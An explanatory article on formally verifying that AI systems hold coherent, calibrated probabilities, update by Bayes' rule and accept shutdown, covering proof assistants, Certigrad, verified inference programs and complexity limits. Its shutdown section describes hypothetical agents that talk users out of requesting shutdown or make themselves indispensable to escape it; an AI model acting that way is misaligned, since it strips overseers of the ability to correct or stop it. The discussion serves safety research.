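# Formally verifying that an AI system represents uncertainty correctly and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule

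## Background: Bayesian belief, calibration, shutdown and formal proof

Many AI systems act on probabilities, such as the chance that a scan shows disease or that a pedestrian is about to cross. Formal verification means proving that a system meets an exact mathematical statement of what it should do, with a computer checking or finding the proof. Can anyone prove, rather than only observe in tests, that a learning system holds sensible probabilities, revises them correctly when evidence arrives, is as confident as it should be, and accepts shutdown? The answer depends largely on whether the proof is about an algorithm on paper, an idealised agent, one particular set of trained weights, a sample of data or a system in use. A result about one of these seldom applies to another without further proof.

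*Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems* (2015), by the Stanford computer scientist Alex Aiken, describes an early attempt to formally verify AI software. Aiken was concerned that testing can miss mistakes in such software, which relies on advanced mathematics and seems to degrade gracefully when it contains errors. A wrong factor in a formula, for instance, may make the answers slightly worse without ever causing a crash, so nobody notices. Aiken proposed writing the program and the proof of its correctness together, and maintaining the proof as part of the software. The plan covered four standard algorithms for probabilistic graphical models (networks that record which uncertain quantities depend directly on which others): Junction Tree, Gibbs sampling, Mean Field and Loopy Belief Propagation. Each needs its own definition of correctness. For example, Junction Tree computes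 exact probabilities, while Gibbs sampling draws random samples that follow the right distribution only in the long run.

The Future of Life Institute's grant page, *Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems*, records a recommended grant of $100,813 and describes the goal as a system that takes beliefs in the form of a probabilistic model, builds an algorithm to update them on observations, and proves that the algorithm follows the laws of probability. Certigrad, a machine-checked training system described in the next section, is a later example of the approach. A proof of this kind does not establish that the starting beliefs are correct, and most of the difficulties discussed below stem from that limitation.

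### Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule relates the credence in a hypothesis $H$ before some data $D$ to the credence after it:

$$P(H\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

Here $P(H)$ is the prior, the credence before the evidence. The likelihood $P(D\mid H)$ is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and $P(H\mid D)$ is the posterior, the credence after the evidence. The denominator is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses, which makes the posteriors sum to 1.

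A coin is either fair, landing heads with probability 0.5, or biased, landing heads with probability 0.8, and the two are equally likely at first. If the first toss is heads, likelihood times prior is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for biased and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for fair, so the credence that the coin is biased rises to 0.4 / 0.65, or 0.615. That posterior becomes the prior for the next toss, and a second head raises it to 0.719. Updating on both heads at once gives the same number, 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.25). If the first toss had been tails, the credence that the coin is biased would have dropped to 0.286.

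Bayes' rule has a short proof. *Logic, Reasoning under Uncertainty and Causality* (Ortega, 2018) starts from ordinary logic, in which what one knows makes a proposition true, makes it false or leaves it open, and replaces "open" with a number, the credence in the proposition. Its two main axioms are that the credences in a proposition and its negation sum to 1, and that the credence in "A and B" equals the credence in A times the credence in B given A. Its axioms are equivalent to the usual axioms of probability. Expanding the credence in "H and D" in both orders gives $P(D)P(H \mid D) = P(H)P(D \mid H)$, and dividing by $P(D)$ gives Bayes' rule.

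Bayes' theorem gives the value of $P(H\mid D)$, but it does not require an agent who learns $D$ to adopt that value as its new credence in $H$. Adopting it is called conditioning. Some theorists do not consider conditioning the only correct way to update. *Learning with Confidence* (Richardson, 2025) treats Bayesian learning as a special case in a wider family of rules, some of which let a learner trust an observation only partly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) shows that an agent who holds a set of probability distributions, and guards against the worst of them, can sometimes do better by ignoring an observation than by conditioning on it.

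### Four specifications

A proof needs a specification, which is an exact mathematical statement of the property to be proved. The specifications for the four properties are roughly as follows.

- Coherence: at any one time the system's credences obey the probability axioms. Each lies between 0 and 1, a certainty gets 1, and the credences in mutually exclusive events add up to the credence that one of them happens.
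- Conditioning: if the system learns $D$ and nothing else, and $P_{\text{old}}(D)>0$, then $P_{\text{new}}(H)=P_{\text{old}}(H\mid D)$ for every hypothesis $H$.
- Calibration: for every probability $p$ that the system states, the events to which it gives $p$ happen in a fraction $p$ of cases.
- Shutdown: the system shuts down when a human requests it, and does not act to prevent the request.

Coherence concerns a single moment, and one can check it by looking at the credences alone. Conditioning links two moments. In the coin example, somebody who jumped from 0.5 to 0.9 after one head would be coherent before and after the toss, and would still have updated wrongly. Calibration brings in the world, since it compares stated probabilities with what happens. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a system that reads retinal scans: of the images it rates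 at 50% for disease, half should in fact show disease, and of those it rates at 80%, eight in ten. (How to put a number on the shortfall is a matter for the section on statistical guarantees.)

Real systems can fail even at coherence. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) discusses Jev, a commercial model that answers each question about an input with a probability. In one audit, its probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should have summed to 1 but were off by 0.064 on average, about five times the noise between repeated calls. Its probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels, which the auditors asked about one at a time, summed to 1.14 on average. The model's documentation describes it as calibrated, although nothing in its design forces separate answers to be consistent.

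### Why one property does not give the others

A system's answers can each be calibrated and still be incoherent together. Suppose a system gives two probabilities for each input, one that A holds and one that A fails. On half of the inputs it answers 0 and ½, on the other half it answers 1 and ½, and A holds exactly on the inputs where its first answer is 1. Each answer is calibrated because A never holds where the system gives it 0, always holds where the system gives it 1, and fails on half of all inputs, which matches the constant ½. Yet the two answers sum to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1. Kato uses this example to show that calibration of the separate answers guarantees coherence only on average. Coherence doesn't guarantee calibration either. A forecaster in a desert who announces a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of dry weather every morning is coherent but wrong, and checking the forecasts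 against one another won't reveal the error.

Calibration is also easy to achieve. Grünwald and Halpern describe a weather forecaster who predicts rain with probability 0.3 every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days. The forecaster is calibrated, and also coherent if "dry" always gets 0.7, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The forecaster never conditions on the day's evidence, such as clouds, pressure or season. Grünwald and Halpern therefore call calibration a minimal requirement, and between two calibrated forecasters they prefer the one with sharper predictions.

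Perfect conditioning does not protect against a bad prior. Suppose the coin in the earlier example does land heads 80% of the time, but that hypothesis has a prior of one in a million. Ten heads in a row multiply its odds by 1.6 ten times, or about 110-fold, so even with exact updating the credence in the truth is still only about 0.00011. The forecast for the next toss remains almost exactly 50%, and it takes about 70 tosses, on average, for the true hypothesis to become as probable as the fair-coin hypothesis.

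This damage is limited as long as the prior on the truth is not zero. Suppose a forecaster's loss on each toss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. A Bayesian who gives hypothesis $h$ the prior $\pi(h)$ assigns any sequence of results at least $\pi(h)$ times the probability that $h$ assigns to it. Taking logarithms shows that the Bayesian's total loss exceeds that of $h$ by at most $\log(1/\pi(h))$, however long the sequence. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of reasoners that are part of the world they reason about, presents the bound in this form, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats a version of it as a core result of Bayesian prediction. With base-2 logarithms, the excess is at most 1 bit for a prior of one half and about 20 bits for a prior of one in a million. If the prior is zero, there is no bound, and no evidence can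 change the credence.

The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent Bayesian must assign probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. That probability is the Bayesian's own, so even a computer-checked proof of the theorem would not show that its forecasts will match actual outcomes. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) explains that such a reasoner is certain of its prior over possible sequences, so a run of bad forecasts may teach it something about the sequence but can never persuade it to change its method. *On Individual Risk* (2014) argues that if calibration fails, an event of which the forecaster was certain has failed to occur, which discredits the forecaster's whole distribution. These readings are compatible because an outside observer can treat miscalibration as a refutation, even though the reasoner has no hypothesis under which its own method is at fault.

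### Misspecification

A system's hypotheses are misspecified when none of them is true. Suppose the coin lands heads 65% of the time, but the system still considers only 0.5 and 0.8. After 1,000 tosses with 650 heads, exact Bayesian updating gives odds of about four million to one in favour of the fair coin, because 0.5 fits the data somewhat better than 0.8 does. The system now predicts heads with probability 0.5, although heads still comes up 65% of the time, and further data makes it more certain that the coin is fair. If the true chance of heads were about 0.661, the two hypotheses would fit equally badly, and the posterior would keep swinging between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

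*Embedded Agency* lists several things that can go wrong here, including miscalibration, endless oscillation, arbitrarily bad estimates of averages, and mistaken conclusions about causes. The bound on total loss still holds, but it only guarantees that the system will predict nearly as well as the best hypothesis it considers, so its predictions can still be poor if all its hypotheses are.

This is the normal case for trained neural networks. Rudner and Toner describe a system that reads handwritten zip codes and must divide its probability among ten digits even when the image shows a squashed insect. Its scores are coherent by construction because they always sum to 1, but none of the ten options describes the image correctly. Adding a "none of the above" option does not help much, since developers lack data for everything that could fall under it. Exact Bayesian inference over a modern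 network's parameters also requires too much computation to carry out, and approximations lose the guarantee that made the method attractive.

### Shutdown as a specification

The shutdown requirement is hard to state precisely, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) compares several versions. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues asked for corrigibility, the disposition of an AI system to accept correction and shutdown. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Elliott Thornley's 2024 version is narrower. It requires the agent to shut down when someone presses a button, to try neither to prevent nor to cause the pressing, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. Without the competence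 clause, a machine that never does anything would meet the requirement. Thorstad replaces the button with any shutdown request, applies the requirement only in stated circumstances, and drops the ban on causing a request, because it may be good for an agent to encourage one when its actions are about to lead to catastrophe.

A fully mathematical version comes from Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*. Let $H=0$ stand for a request to shut down and $S=0$ for the event that the system, along with any further agents it has created, has shut down. Obedience is the condition

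$$P(S=0\mid \mathrm{do}(H=0))=1$$

where "do" means that one imposes the request from outside, whatever the agent did beforehand to influence it. A weaker condition would require only that no actual request ever goes unheeded, and a chatbot that talked every user out of asking would satisfy it trivially. Even the stronger condition does not forbid the talking. It settles only what happens once a request exists.

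Carey and Everitt therefore add two conditions. The agent must ensure that the human is vigilant, meaning that the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information available, stopping the agent has higher expected value than letting it continue. The agent must also be cautious, so that shutting it down leaves the human no worse off, in expectation, than a neutral baseline; otherwise it could escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. From the three conditions together they prove that the agent's expected value to the human is not negative. (The off-switch game, a simpler model of the same problem, belongs to the section on ideal agents.)

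The definition concerns behaviour, not intentions, which makes it easier to test because no one needs to look inside the agent. It also describes the agent together with a particular human, so a proof about the agent's code alone could not establish that the definition is met. The same code might satisfy it with an attentive overseer but not with a distracted one.

### Proofs, tests and the trusted base

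A test runs a program on some inputs and compares the results with what they should be. A formal proof shows, by explicit logical steps, that a property holds for every input that meets the stated assumptions. Programs that handle probabilities are hard to test because a correct sampler gives different outputs on different runs. There is often no single right answer to compare with, and a small bias is hard to distinguish from random variation.

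A proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, is software that checks every step of a formal proof. A small piece of code called the kernel makes the final check. Programmers have written Lean's kernel in several languages because a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Someone must still confirm that the theorem is the intended one. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community vouched for the statement as well as the proof when it certified the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

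*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment on a compression program. AI agents had written the program in Lean and proved that, for any data under one gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. An AI agent then put the program through more than 105 million test runs and found no memory errors in the proved code. It did find a crash in the part that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which every running Lean program depends.

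The runtime is part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to apply to the running system, such as the checker, the compiler and the hardware. How much the trusted base includes depends partly on the proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in how Lean extracted parts of a text string. For one extremely large position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code gave the whole string. Anything can be proved from this contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault. The "proof" relied on an option that adds the compiler to the trusted base, and Lean's printed list of the proof's axioms showed this.

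Lean's reference manual recommends a tool called comparator for high-risk situations, including checking proofs from an unaligned AI. The tool's guarantees depend on assumptions listed in its documentation, including that the kernel is correct and that the proof cannot break out of its sandbox. Under these assumptions, comparator guarantees that a proof it accepts establishes the statement the user wrote, uses only permitted axioms, and passes the kernel. If the user turns on a second kernel, only one of the two needs to be correct.

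Every verification result has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ", as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) puts it. The paper points out that a verified agent can still go wrong if the assumptions are false in the real world or the requirements are the wrong ones. Its example of wrong requirements is a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to collect as much dirt as possible, so it keeps dumping out its dirt and collecting it again. No proof can rule out this kind of error, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to check the specification against.

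How much φ must assume differs greatly among the four properties. Coherence requires few assumptions, since a program that divides a list of positive scores by their total produces coherent probabilities whatever the world is like. A proof of correct conditioning must take the prior and the likelihoods as given. For shutdown, φ must include assumptions about how a human will behave. For calibration on future cases, it must include a claim about the data to come, usually that they will resemble the data already seen. Rudner and Toner observe that this assumption often fails in use, and that the failure is often impossible to detect.

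## Machine-checked proofs that an inference program is correct

To prove that a program computes a posterior, we first need to define the program mathematically. A program that doubles a number corresponds to the function $n \mapsto 2n$. A program that draws random numbers can give a different output on every run, so it corresponds to a probability distribution over outputs. The proof must then show that this distribution equals the posterior.

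Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization*, explain how to build up such a meaning from two operations. "Return" turns a fixed value into the distribution that gives it probability 1. "Bind" chains two random steps. If $\mu$ is the distribution of the first result, and $f(x)$ is the distribution of the second result when the first is $x$, then the probability that the second result falls in a set $A$ is

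$$\mathrm{bind}(\mu,f)(A)=\int f(x)(A)\,d\mu(x)$$

Suppose a program picks a coin's chance of heads, $\theta$, uniformly between 0 and 1 and then tosses the coin. The formula gives heads a probability of $\int_0^1 \theta\,d\theta = 1/2$. Lean cannot simplify integrals by running them like ordinary code, which makes proofs about longer programs laborious. Tristan and colleagues avoided this by automatically rewriting each program as an ordinary function of uniform random numbers drawn in advance. They used the method to verify a fairness property of a model for a Bayesian hypothesis test. They first had to write about 2,500 lines of probability theory, because Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, had none at the time.

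### The posterior in Mathlib

Mathlib now has a large probability section that includes a general definition of the posterior. Degenne (2025) describes the two ideas behind it in *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library*.

A Markov kernel is a rule that assigns a probability distribution to each input (it is unrelated to the kernel that checks Lean's proofs). In Degenne's weather example, the next day is good with probability 0.8 after a good day and 0.4 after a bad day. A likelihood is also a Markov kernel, since it assigns each hypothesis a distribution over possible data.

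Disintegration splits the joint distribution of two quantities into the distribution of the first and a Markov kernel that gives the distribution of the second for each value of the first. To obtain the posterior, Mathlib combines the prior and the likelihood into a joint distribution of hypothesis and data. It then swaps the two so that the data come first, and disintegrates the result. The resulting kernel takes data as input and gives a distribution over hypotheses. In the weather example, suppose today is equally likely to be good or bad. The joint probability of two good days is 0.4, and that of a bad day followed by a good one is 0.2. If tomorrow turns out good, the posterior probability that today was good is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or two thirds.

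For a finite example like this, dividing by $P(D)$ works equally well. Disintegration matters when the data are continuous, because any exact measurement, such as a length of 1.7320508... metres, then has probability zero and the simple form of Bayes' rule gives 0/0. Disintegration still works if the space of hypotheses meets certain conditions, which most spaces in applied mathematics do. The resulting posterior is unique except on a set of data values with total probability zero.

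To check that the definition is right, Degenne also proved that the posterior defined this way satisfies Bayes' theorem. When the hypotheses are countable, the proof needs no further conditions. Otherwise, it assumes that, for almost every hypothesis, any data that are impossible overall are also impossible under that hypothesis. This work defines what a correct answer is, but it doesn't provide a program that computes one.

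### Certigrad

Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, used Lean to build and verify a working training system called Certigrad. They were motivated by how easily errors in machine-learning code are mistaken for other problems. If training stalls, developers tend to blame noisy data, a poor model or numerical instability, though the cause may be a bug.

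A small example shows how a proof exposes a bug. The function $\log(1+e^x)$ has the derivative $e^x/(1+e^x)$, but suppose a programmer writes $1/(1+e^x)$. When the programmer tries to prove the code correct, Lean works out the true derivative and leaves the goal

$$\frac{1}{1+e^x}=\frac{e^x}{1+e^x}$$

which is unprovable because it must hold for every $x$. The right-hand side is also the correct code. A test at $x=0$ would have missed the mistake, since both sides equal one half there.

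Certigrad trains models that take the form of stochastic computation graphs. These are networks of operations in which some nodes calculate a value and others draw one at random. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the average total of the graph's final nodes over all the random draws. To reduce it, the system needs the gradient, meaning the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the parameters change. It usually cannot calculate this average exactly, so it estimates the gradient from random draws. The main theorem is that the estimates are unbiased:

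$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{bprop}(g,\theta,X)\big]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cost}(g,X)\big]$$

Here $g$ is the graph, $\theta$ its parameters, $X$ the values at its nodes, and bprop the procedure that Certigrad runs. The theorem covers every graph that meets four preconditions: the graph is well formed, the required derivatives exist, the integrals exist, and differentiation and integration can be exchanged. Selsam and colleagues also wrote a program that tries to prove these preconditions automatically for a given model.

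They started with a placeholder that always returned zero and used the failed proof steps to work out what the code had to do. They then wrote a faster version, which stores intermediate results, and tried to prove it equivalent to the first. This code was short, but the proof attempt exposed two bugs in it, one conceptual and one syntactic. The work also exposed errors in the specification, where the first statement of the theorem lacked several preconditions.

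Selsam and colleagues also took a risk by assuming the standard properties of real numbers and integrals as axioms instead of deriving them from first principles. A careless axiom can introduce a contradiction. For instance, "$x/x=1$ for all $x$" leads to $0=1$ unless $x=0$ is excluded. Their first draft deliberately used unsound axioms that left out conditions on integrals. When they repaired the axioms, the theorem gained two preconditions but the code did not change.

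To test whether the verified system was practical, Certigrad's developers used it to train a variational autoencoder on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. This kind of model learns to compress images into a few hidden variables and reconstruct them. The developers also trained the same model in TensorFlow, a standard machine-learning system, on the same number of processor cores. The loss fell at the same rate in both, and Certigrad took only 7% longer for each pass through the data. The proofs don't slow the program down, because Lean checks them once, during development.

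The proof did not cover everything that ran in this experiment. The theorem is about exact real numbers, but the computer used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results. For speed, Certigrad also used Eigen, an existing C++ library, for matrix operations, and nobody had proved that Eigen computes the same functions as the verified definitions. For the theorem to apply, the random number generator also had to behave like the ideal distributions in the proof. Selsam and colleagues note that verifying the arithmetic and the matrix code is possible in principle.

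The theorem also does not cover the trained model. An unbiased gradient estimate is right on average, but individual estimates may be so noisy that training makes little progress. Even with good gradients, training may settle on poor parameters, and the model's probabilities may be badly calibrated. The theorem is about the training algorithm, so it would still hold if someone replaced the digits with meaningless images and the model learned nothing.

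### Programs that condition on data

Certigrad's theorem concerns gradients. Other projects come closer to verifying the Bayesian update itself, and each covers a different part of the work.

Many inference methods need the model's density, a formula for how probable each combination of parameters and data is. For fixed data the posterior is proportional to this formula, so a mistake in deriving it can make the posterior wrong. *A Verified Compiler for Probability Density Functions* (Eberl, Hölzl and Nipkow, 2017) presents a compiler, written in Isabelle, that derives the formula from a short probabilistic program. The paper proves that any formula the compiler returns is a correct density for the program's output, but not that the compiler always returns one.

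Their test program draws $x$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability $x$. It outputs $x+1$ for heads and $x$ for tails. The compiler's result simplifies to the density $1-z$ for outputs $z$ between 0 and 1, and $z-1$ for outputs between 1 and 2. The project took about three months and 10,000 lines of Isabelle, a third of which was general mathematics missing from the existing library. As in Certigrad, the proof assumes exact real numbers.

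A programmer who has the densities must still combine them correctly. *Verifying Handcoded Probabilistic Inference Procedures* (Atkinson, Yang and Carbin, 2018) presents Shuffle, a programming language that enforces this through types, the labels a compiler uses to reject meaningless operations. Each piece of code has a label such as "density of A given B". If a programmer multiplies a density of A given B and C by a density of B given C, Shuffle labels the product a density of A and B given C, as the rules of probability require. It rejects combinations that no rule allows. On the benchmarks, the code Shuffle generates ran at least 3.1 times as fast as that of Venture, an earlier system. Shuffle does not check a programmer's claims that two quantities are independent, but it writes them all to a log for a human to audit.

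Program logics also let users prove specific facts about a program's posterior. *Formal Verification of Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs* (Sato, Aguirre and colleagues, 2018) includes a proof rule that is a direct form of Bayes' theorem. Under this rule, the probability of an event after an observation is the prior probability of both together, divided by the prior probability of the observation. In one example, the program draws two numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and observes that the first is below 1/2 or the second is above 1/2. The observation has prior probability 3/4. The prior probability that the observation holds and the first number is above 1/2 is 1/4, so the rule gives a posterior probability of 1/3 that the first number is above 1/2.

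*Bayesian Separation Logic* (Ho, Wu and Raad, 2025) proves facts about a program one line at a time. Its first example is about a coin whose chance of heads, $X$, is unknown. The program draws $X$ uniformly between 0 and 1, observes heads on one toss and tails on the next, and returns $X$. The goal is to prove that the returned value averages one half.

After the first line, the logic's rule for sampling shows that $X$ is uniform, with density 1. The next rule shows that if $X$ equals $x$, the toss lands heads with probability $x$. Observing heads discards the runs in which the toss came up tails, so the value $x$ has likelihood $x$. The proof then uses a version of Bayes' theorem that Ho and colleagues built into the logic to combine the prior density of 1 with the likelihood $x$, which gives a posterior proportional to $x$. The area under the curve $x$ is 1/2, so the posterior density is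 $2x$, and its mean is 2/3.

The logic records that a nonzero scaling factor exists, so the proof can set it aside. The same steps apply to the second toss. Tails has likelihood $1-x$, so the posterior is proportional to $2x(1-x)$. The area under this curve is 1/3, and dividing by it gives $6x(1-x)$, a symmetrical hump with a mean of 1/2. Multiplying the two scaling factors gives 1/6, the prior probability of heads followed by tails.

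Proofs in this logic hold only if the scaling factor is not zero, which amounts to the condition $P(D)>0$ in Bayes' rule. Sato and colleagues likewise assume that a program never observes an event of probability zero. Such proofs are also reliable only if the logic's rules are sound. Ho and colleagues proved the rules sound on paper and left a machine-checked proof in Rocq for future work, so their results are not yet as well assured as Certigrad's or the Isabelle compiler's.

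### Correctness for approximate methods

All the posteriors above are exact, but exact inference is too slow for most large models, for reasons the next section covers. Programs for those models approximate the posterior, so proving them correct can't mean proving that their output equals it.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a random walk over the hypotheses, designed so that the share of time spent at each hypothesis approaches its posterior probability. In the coin example of the previous section, one toss landed heads, and likelihood times prior was 0.4 for the biased coin and 0.25 for the fair one. Suppose the walk always moves from "fair" to "biased", but moves back with probability 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.625 and otherwise stays at "biased". In the long run, moves in the two directions must balance, which happens when the walk spends 61.5% of its time at "biased", the correct posterior. This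 calculation uses only the ratio of the two numbers, so it doesn't require $P(D)$, which is often the hardest part to compute.

The usual correctness proof has two parts. The first shows that if the walk's position already follows the posterior, it still does after another step. The second shows that the walk can get from any hypothesis to any other and does not fall into a fixed cycle. Together these imply that the walk converges to the posterior, but they don't show how quickly. Suppose a second walk follows the same rule but considers moving only once in a million steps, on average. The same proof applies, and the walk converges to the same posterior. But if it starts at "fair", there is a 99.9% chance that it will still be there after 1,000 steps, and the program will report a credence of zero in the biased coin.

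Shuffle marks this distinction by labeling code that samples directly from a distribution differently from code that takes a single step of such a walk. Its guarantee for the walk holds only as the number of steps approaches infinity, and the programmer must choose how many to run. Atkinson and colleagues point out that no algorithm can determine the right number in general. Mathematicians can bound the error for particular walks, but each bound requires its own proof.

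Finite guarantees are easier when a program can draw independent samples from the right distribution. Sato and colleagues verified a program that estimates the average of a quantity from $n$ such samples. If the quantity has variance $\sigma^2$, the probability that the estimate is wrong by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n\varepsilon^2}$$

When the quantity is a yes-or-no event, its variance is at most 1/4. With 100,000 independent samples, the estimated probability therefore has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong by 0.01 or more. People generally use MCMC because they cannot draw independent samples from the posterior, so this bound does not help them.

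Variational inference takes a different approach. It picks a family of simple distributions and searches for the member $q$ that comes closest to the posterior. The search relies on the identity

$$\log P(D)=\mathcal{L}(q)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid D)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}(q)=\mathbb{E}_{H\sim q}\!\left[\log\frac{P(D\mid H)\,P(H)}{q(H)}\right]$$

The KL term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the posterior. It is never negative, so $\mathcal{L}(q)$ is a lower bound on $\log P(D)$, and raising $\mathcal{L}(q)$ brings $q$ closer to the posterior. In the coin example, a $q$ that gives each coin probability one half has $\mathcal{L}(q)=-0.458$, while $\log P(D)=\log 0.65=-0.431$ (using natural logarithms). The divergence is the difference, 0.027, which can be calculated here only because $P(D)$ is known. In a large model $P(D)$ is not known, so a high $\mathcal{L}(q)$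 does not show how far $q$ still is from the posterior. If the posterior lies outside the family, the divergence will stay above zero however good the search is.

Certigrad's autoencoder uses variational inference of this kind. The bound and Certigrad's theorem together show that training follows correct estimates of the gradient of a valid bound. They do not give a limit on the error in the resulting posterior.

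### Simulation-based calibration

Most inference code has no proof, and statisticians test it instead. One of the main tests is simulation-based calibration. The tester draws a parameter from the prior, simulates data from the likelihood given that parameter, and runs the inference program on the data to get, say, nine draws from what should be the posterior. The tester then records where the original parameter ranks among the nine and repeats the procedure many times.

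If the program is correct and its draws are independent, each of the ten possible ranks should come up equally often. By Bayes' rule, the original parameter is itself a draw from the posterior given the simulated data, so it has the same distribution as the other nine draws. The original parameter will rank first or last too often if the program's posteriors are too narrow, and near the middle too often if they are too wide.

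Unlike the proofs above, the test runs the real program, including its floating-point arithmetic, matrix library and random number generator, so it could catch a bug in Eigen that Certigrad's proof would miss. However, it can only detect errors large enough to stand out from chance. In 1,000 repetitions each rank should come up about 100 times, give or take 10, so a bug that raised one rank's frequency from 10% to 10.5% would probably go unnoticed. The test may also miss a bug that affects only rare data.

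A faulty program can also pass the test no matter how many times one repeats it. If the program ignores the data and returns draws from the prior, the original parameter is still one of ten draws from the same distribution, so all ranks are equally likely. The forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day has the same weakness. A proof that the output equals the posterior would rule out such a program. Testers can partly address the weakness by ranking quantities that depend on both the data and the parameter, such as the likelihood.

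The test simulates data from the program's own prior and likelihood, so a program with a badly wrong model can still pass. Despite its name, the test therefore does not show that a system's probabilities will match real events.

### The prior and likelihood as premises

The same is true of the proofs, because a proof assistant does not check whether a theorem's hypotheses hold, though it does force the author to state them all. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (Coretto, 2026) formalised five classical results in statistics and found that the proofs needed 32 substantive conditions. The published sources stated 22 of these and assumed nine without stating them. The remaining one concerned a step that relied on a form of the law of large numbers too weak to support it, a gap with a known repair.

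For an inference program, the prior and likelihood are among these hypotheses. The main example in the paper on Shuffle is a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off. In the text, Atkinson and colleagues give a burglary a prior probability of 0.1% and an earthquake 0.2%, but the program printed a few pages later has the two numbers swapped. Shuffle cannot detect the swap, because the programmer supplies the priors as part of the model, and the rules of probability apply equally well to either version. Hearing the alarm raises the credence in a burglary to about 37% with the priors in the text and about 59% with those in the program. Each figure is the correct posterior for its prior, and finding out which prior fits the house requires data about burglaries and earthquakes.

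## Theorems on what cannot be computed or decided

A Lean proof can show that one inference program is correct. Several well-known theorems show that no program can do certain related jobs, but most of them rule out only a method that would work for every model or every program. Those theorems don't support the conclusion people sometimes draw from them, that nobody could ever verify an AI system.

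### The cost of exact updating

In the coin example, the denominator of Bayes' rule was a sum of two terms. If a system reasons about 100 yes-or-no variables, such as diseases and symptoms, those variables have $2^{100}$ joint states, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. Adding up their probabilities at a billion states per second would take about 40 trillion years.

A Bayesian network describes such a system compactly. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables it directly depends on. The probability of a joint state is the product of one entry from each table. If no variable has more than three parents, 100 variables need at most 800 numbers. Even with a compact description, though, there may be no quick way to compute posteriors.

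Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A program that did this inference quickly for every network could also quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe no such program exists. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that inference is this hard because a network can encode the satisfiability problem, which asks whether any assignment of true or false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true.

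Here is one way to do it. Let each of $n$ switches be a fair coin toss, and toss one more coin, A. The system then learns that either A landed heads and the switches satisfy the formula, or A landed tails and every switch is on. If $k$ settings of the switches satisfy the formula, then $k$ equally likely cases have A landing heads and one has it landing tails, so

$$P(\text{A is heads}\mid D)=\frac{k}{k+1}$$

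This posterior is 0 if nothing satisfies the formula and at least 1/2 if something does, so even an answer within 0.2 of the true value would solve the satisfiability problem. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard for both absolute and relative error. Unless NP = RP, randomised algorithms can't do it in polynomial time either. MCMC therefore probably can't be made both fast and guaranteed accurate on every network.

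Inference is much easier in some restricted classes of network. It takes time proportional to the size of the network if all the variables are discrete and at most one path connects any two of them. *Inference in Hybrid Networks* (2013) shows that inference becomes NP-hard again if the network mixes yes-or-no variables with continuous ones, even with at most one path between any two variables. Unless every NP problem has a fast solution, no fast algorithm for these mixed networks can guarantee an error below 0.5, which is the maximum error of a program that always answers "0.5".

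In 1997, however, Dagum and Luby gave a fast randomised algorithm for networks in which the parents' values don't change a variable's probabilities by too large a factor. If an alarm sounds with probability 0.8 during a burglary and 0.2 otherwise, the factor is 4. In the satisfiability encoding it is infinite, because the formula is true with probability 1 for some switch settings and 0 for others. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (2013) argues that worst-case hardness is no reason to stop looking for faster methods. It uses an estimate of running time to find the hardest parts of a network and break them up.

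A specification has to state the class of models and the permitted error. If it requires fast, accurate posteriors for every network, probably no program can meet it, so there is nothing to verify.

### Posteriors that no program can compute

Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, constructed models that a program can sample from to any accuracy, but whose posteriors no program can compute, even with unlimited time.

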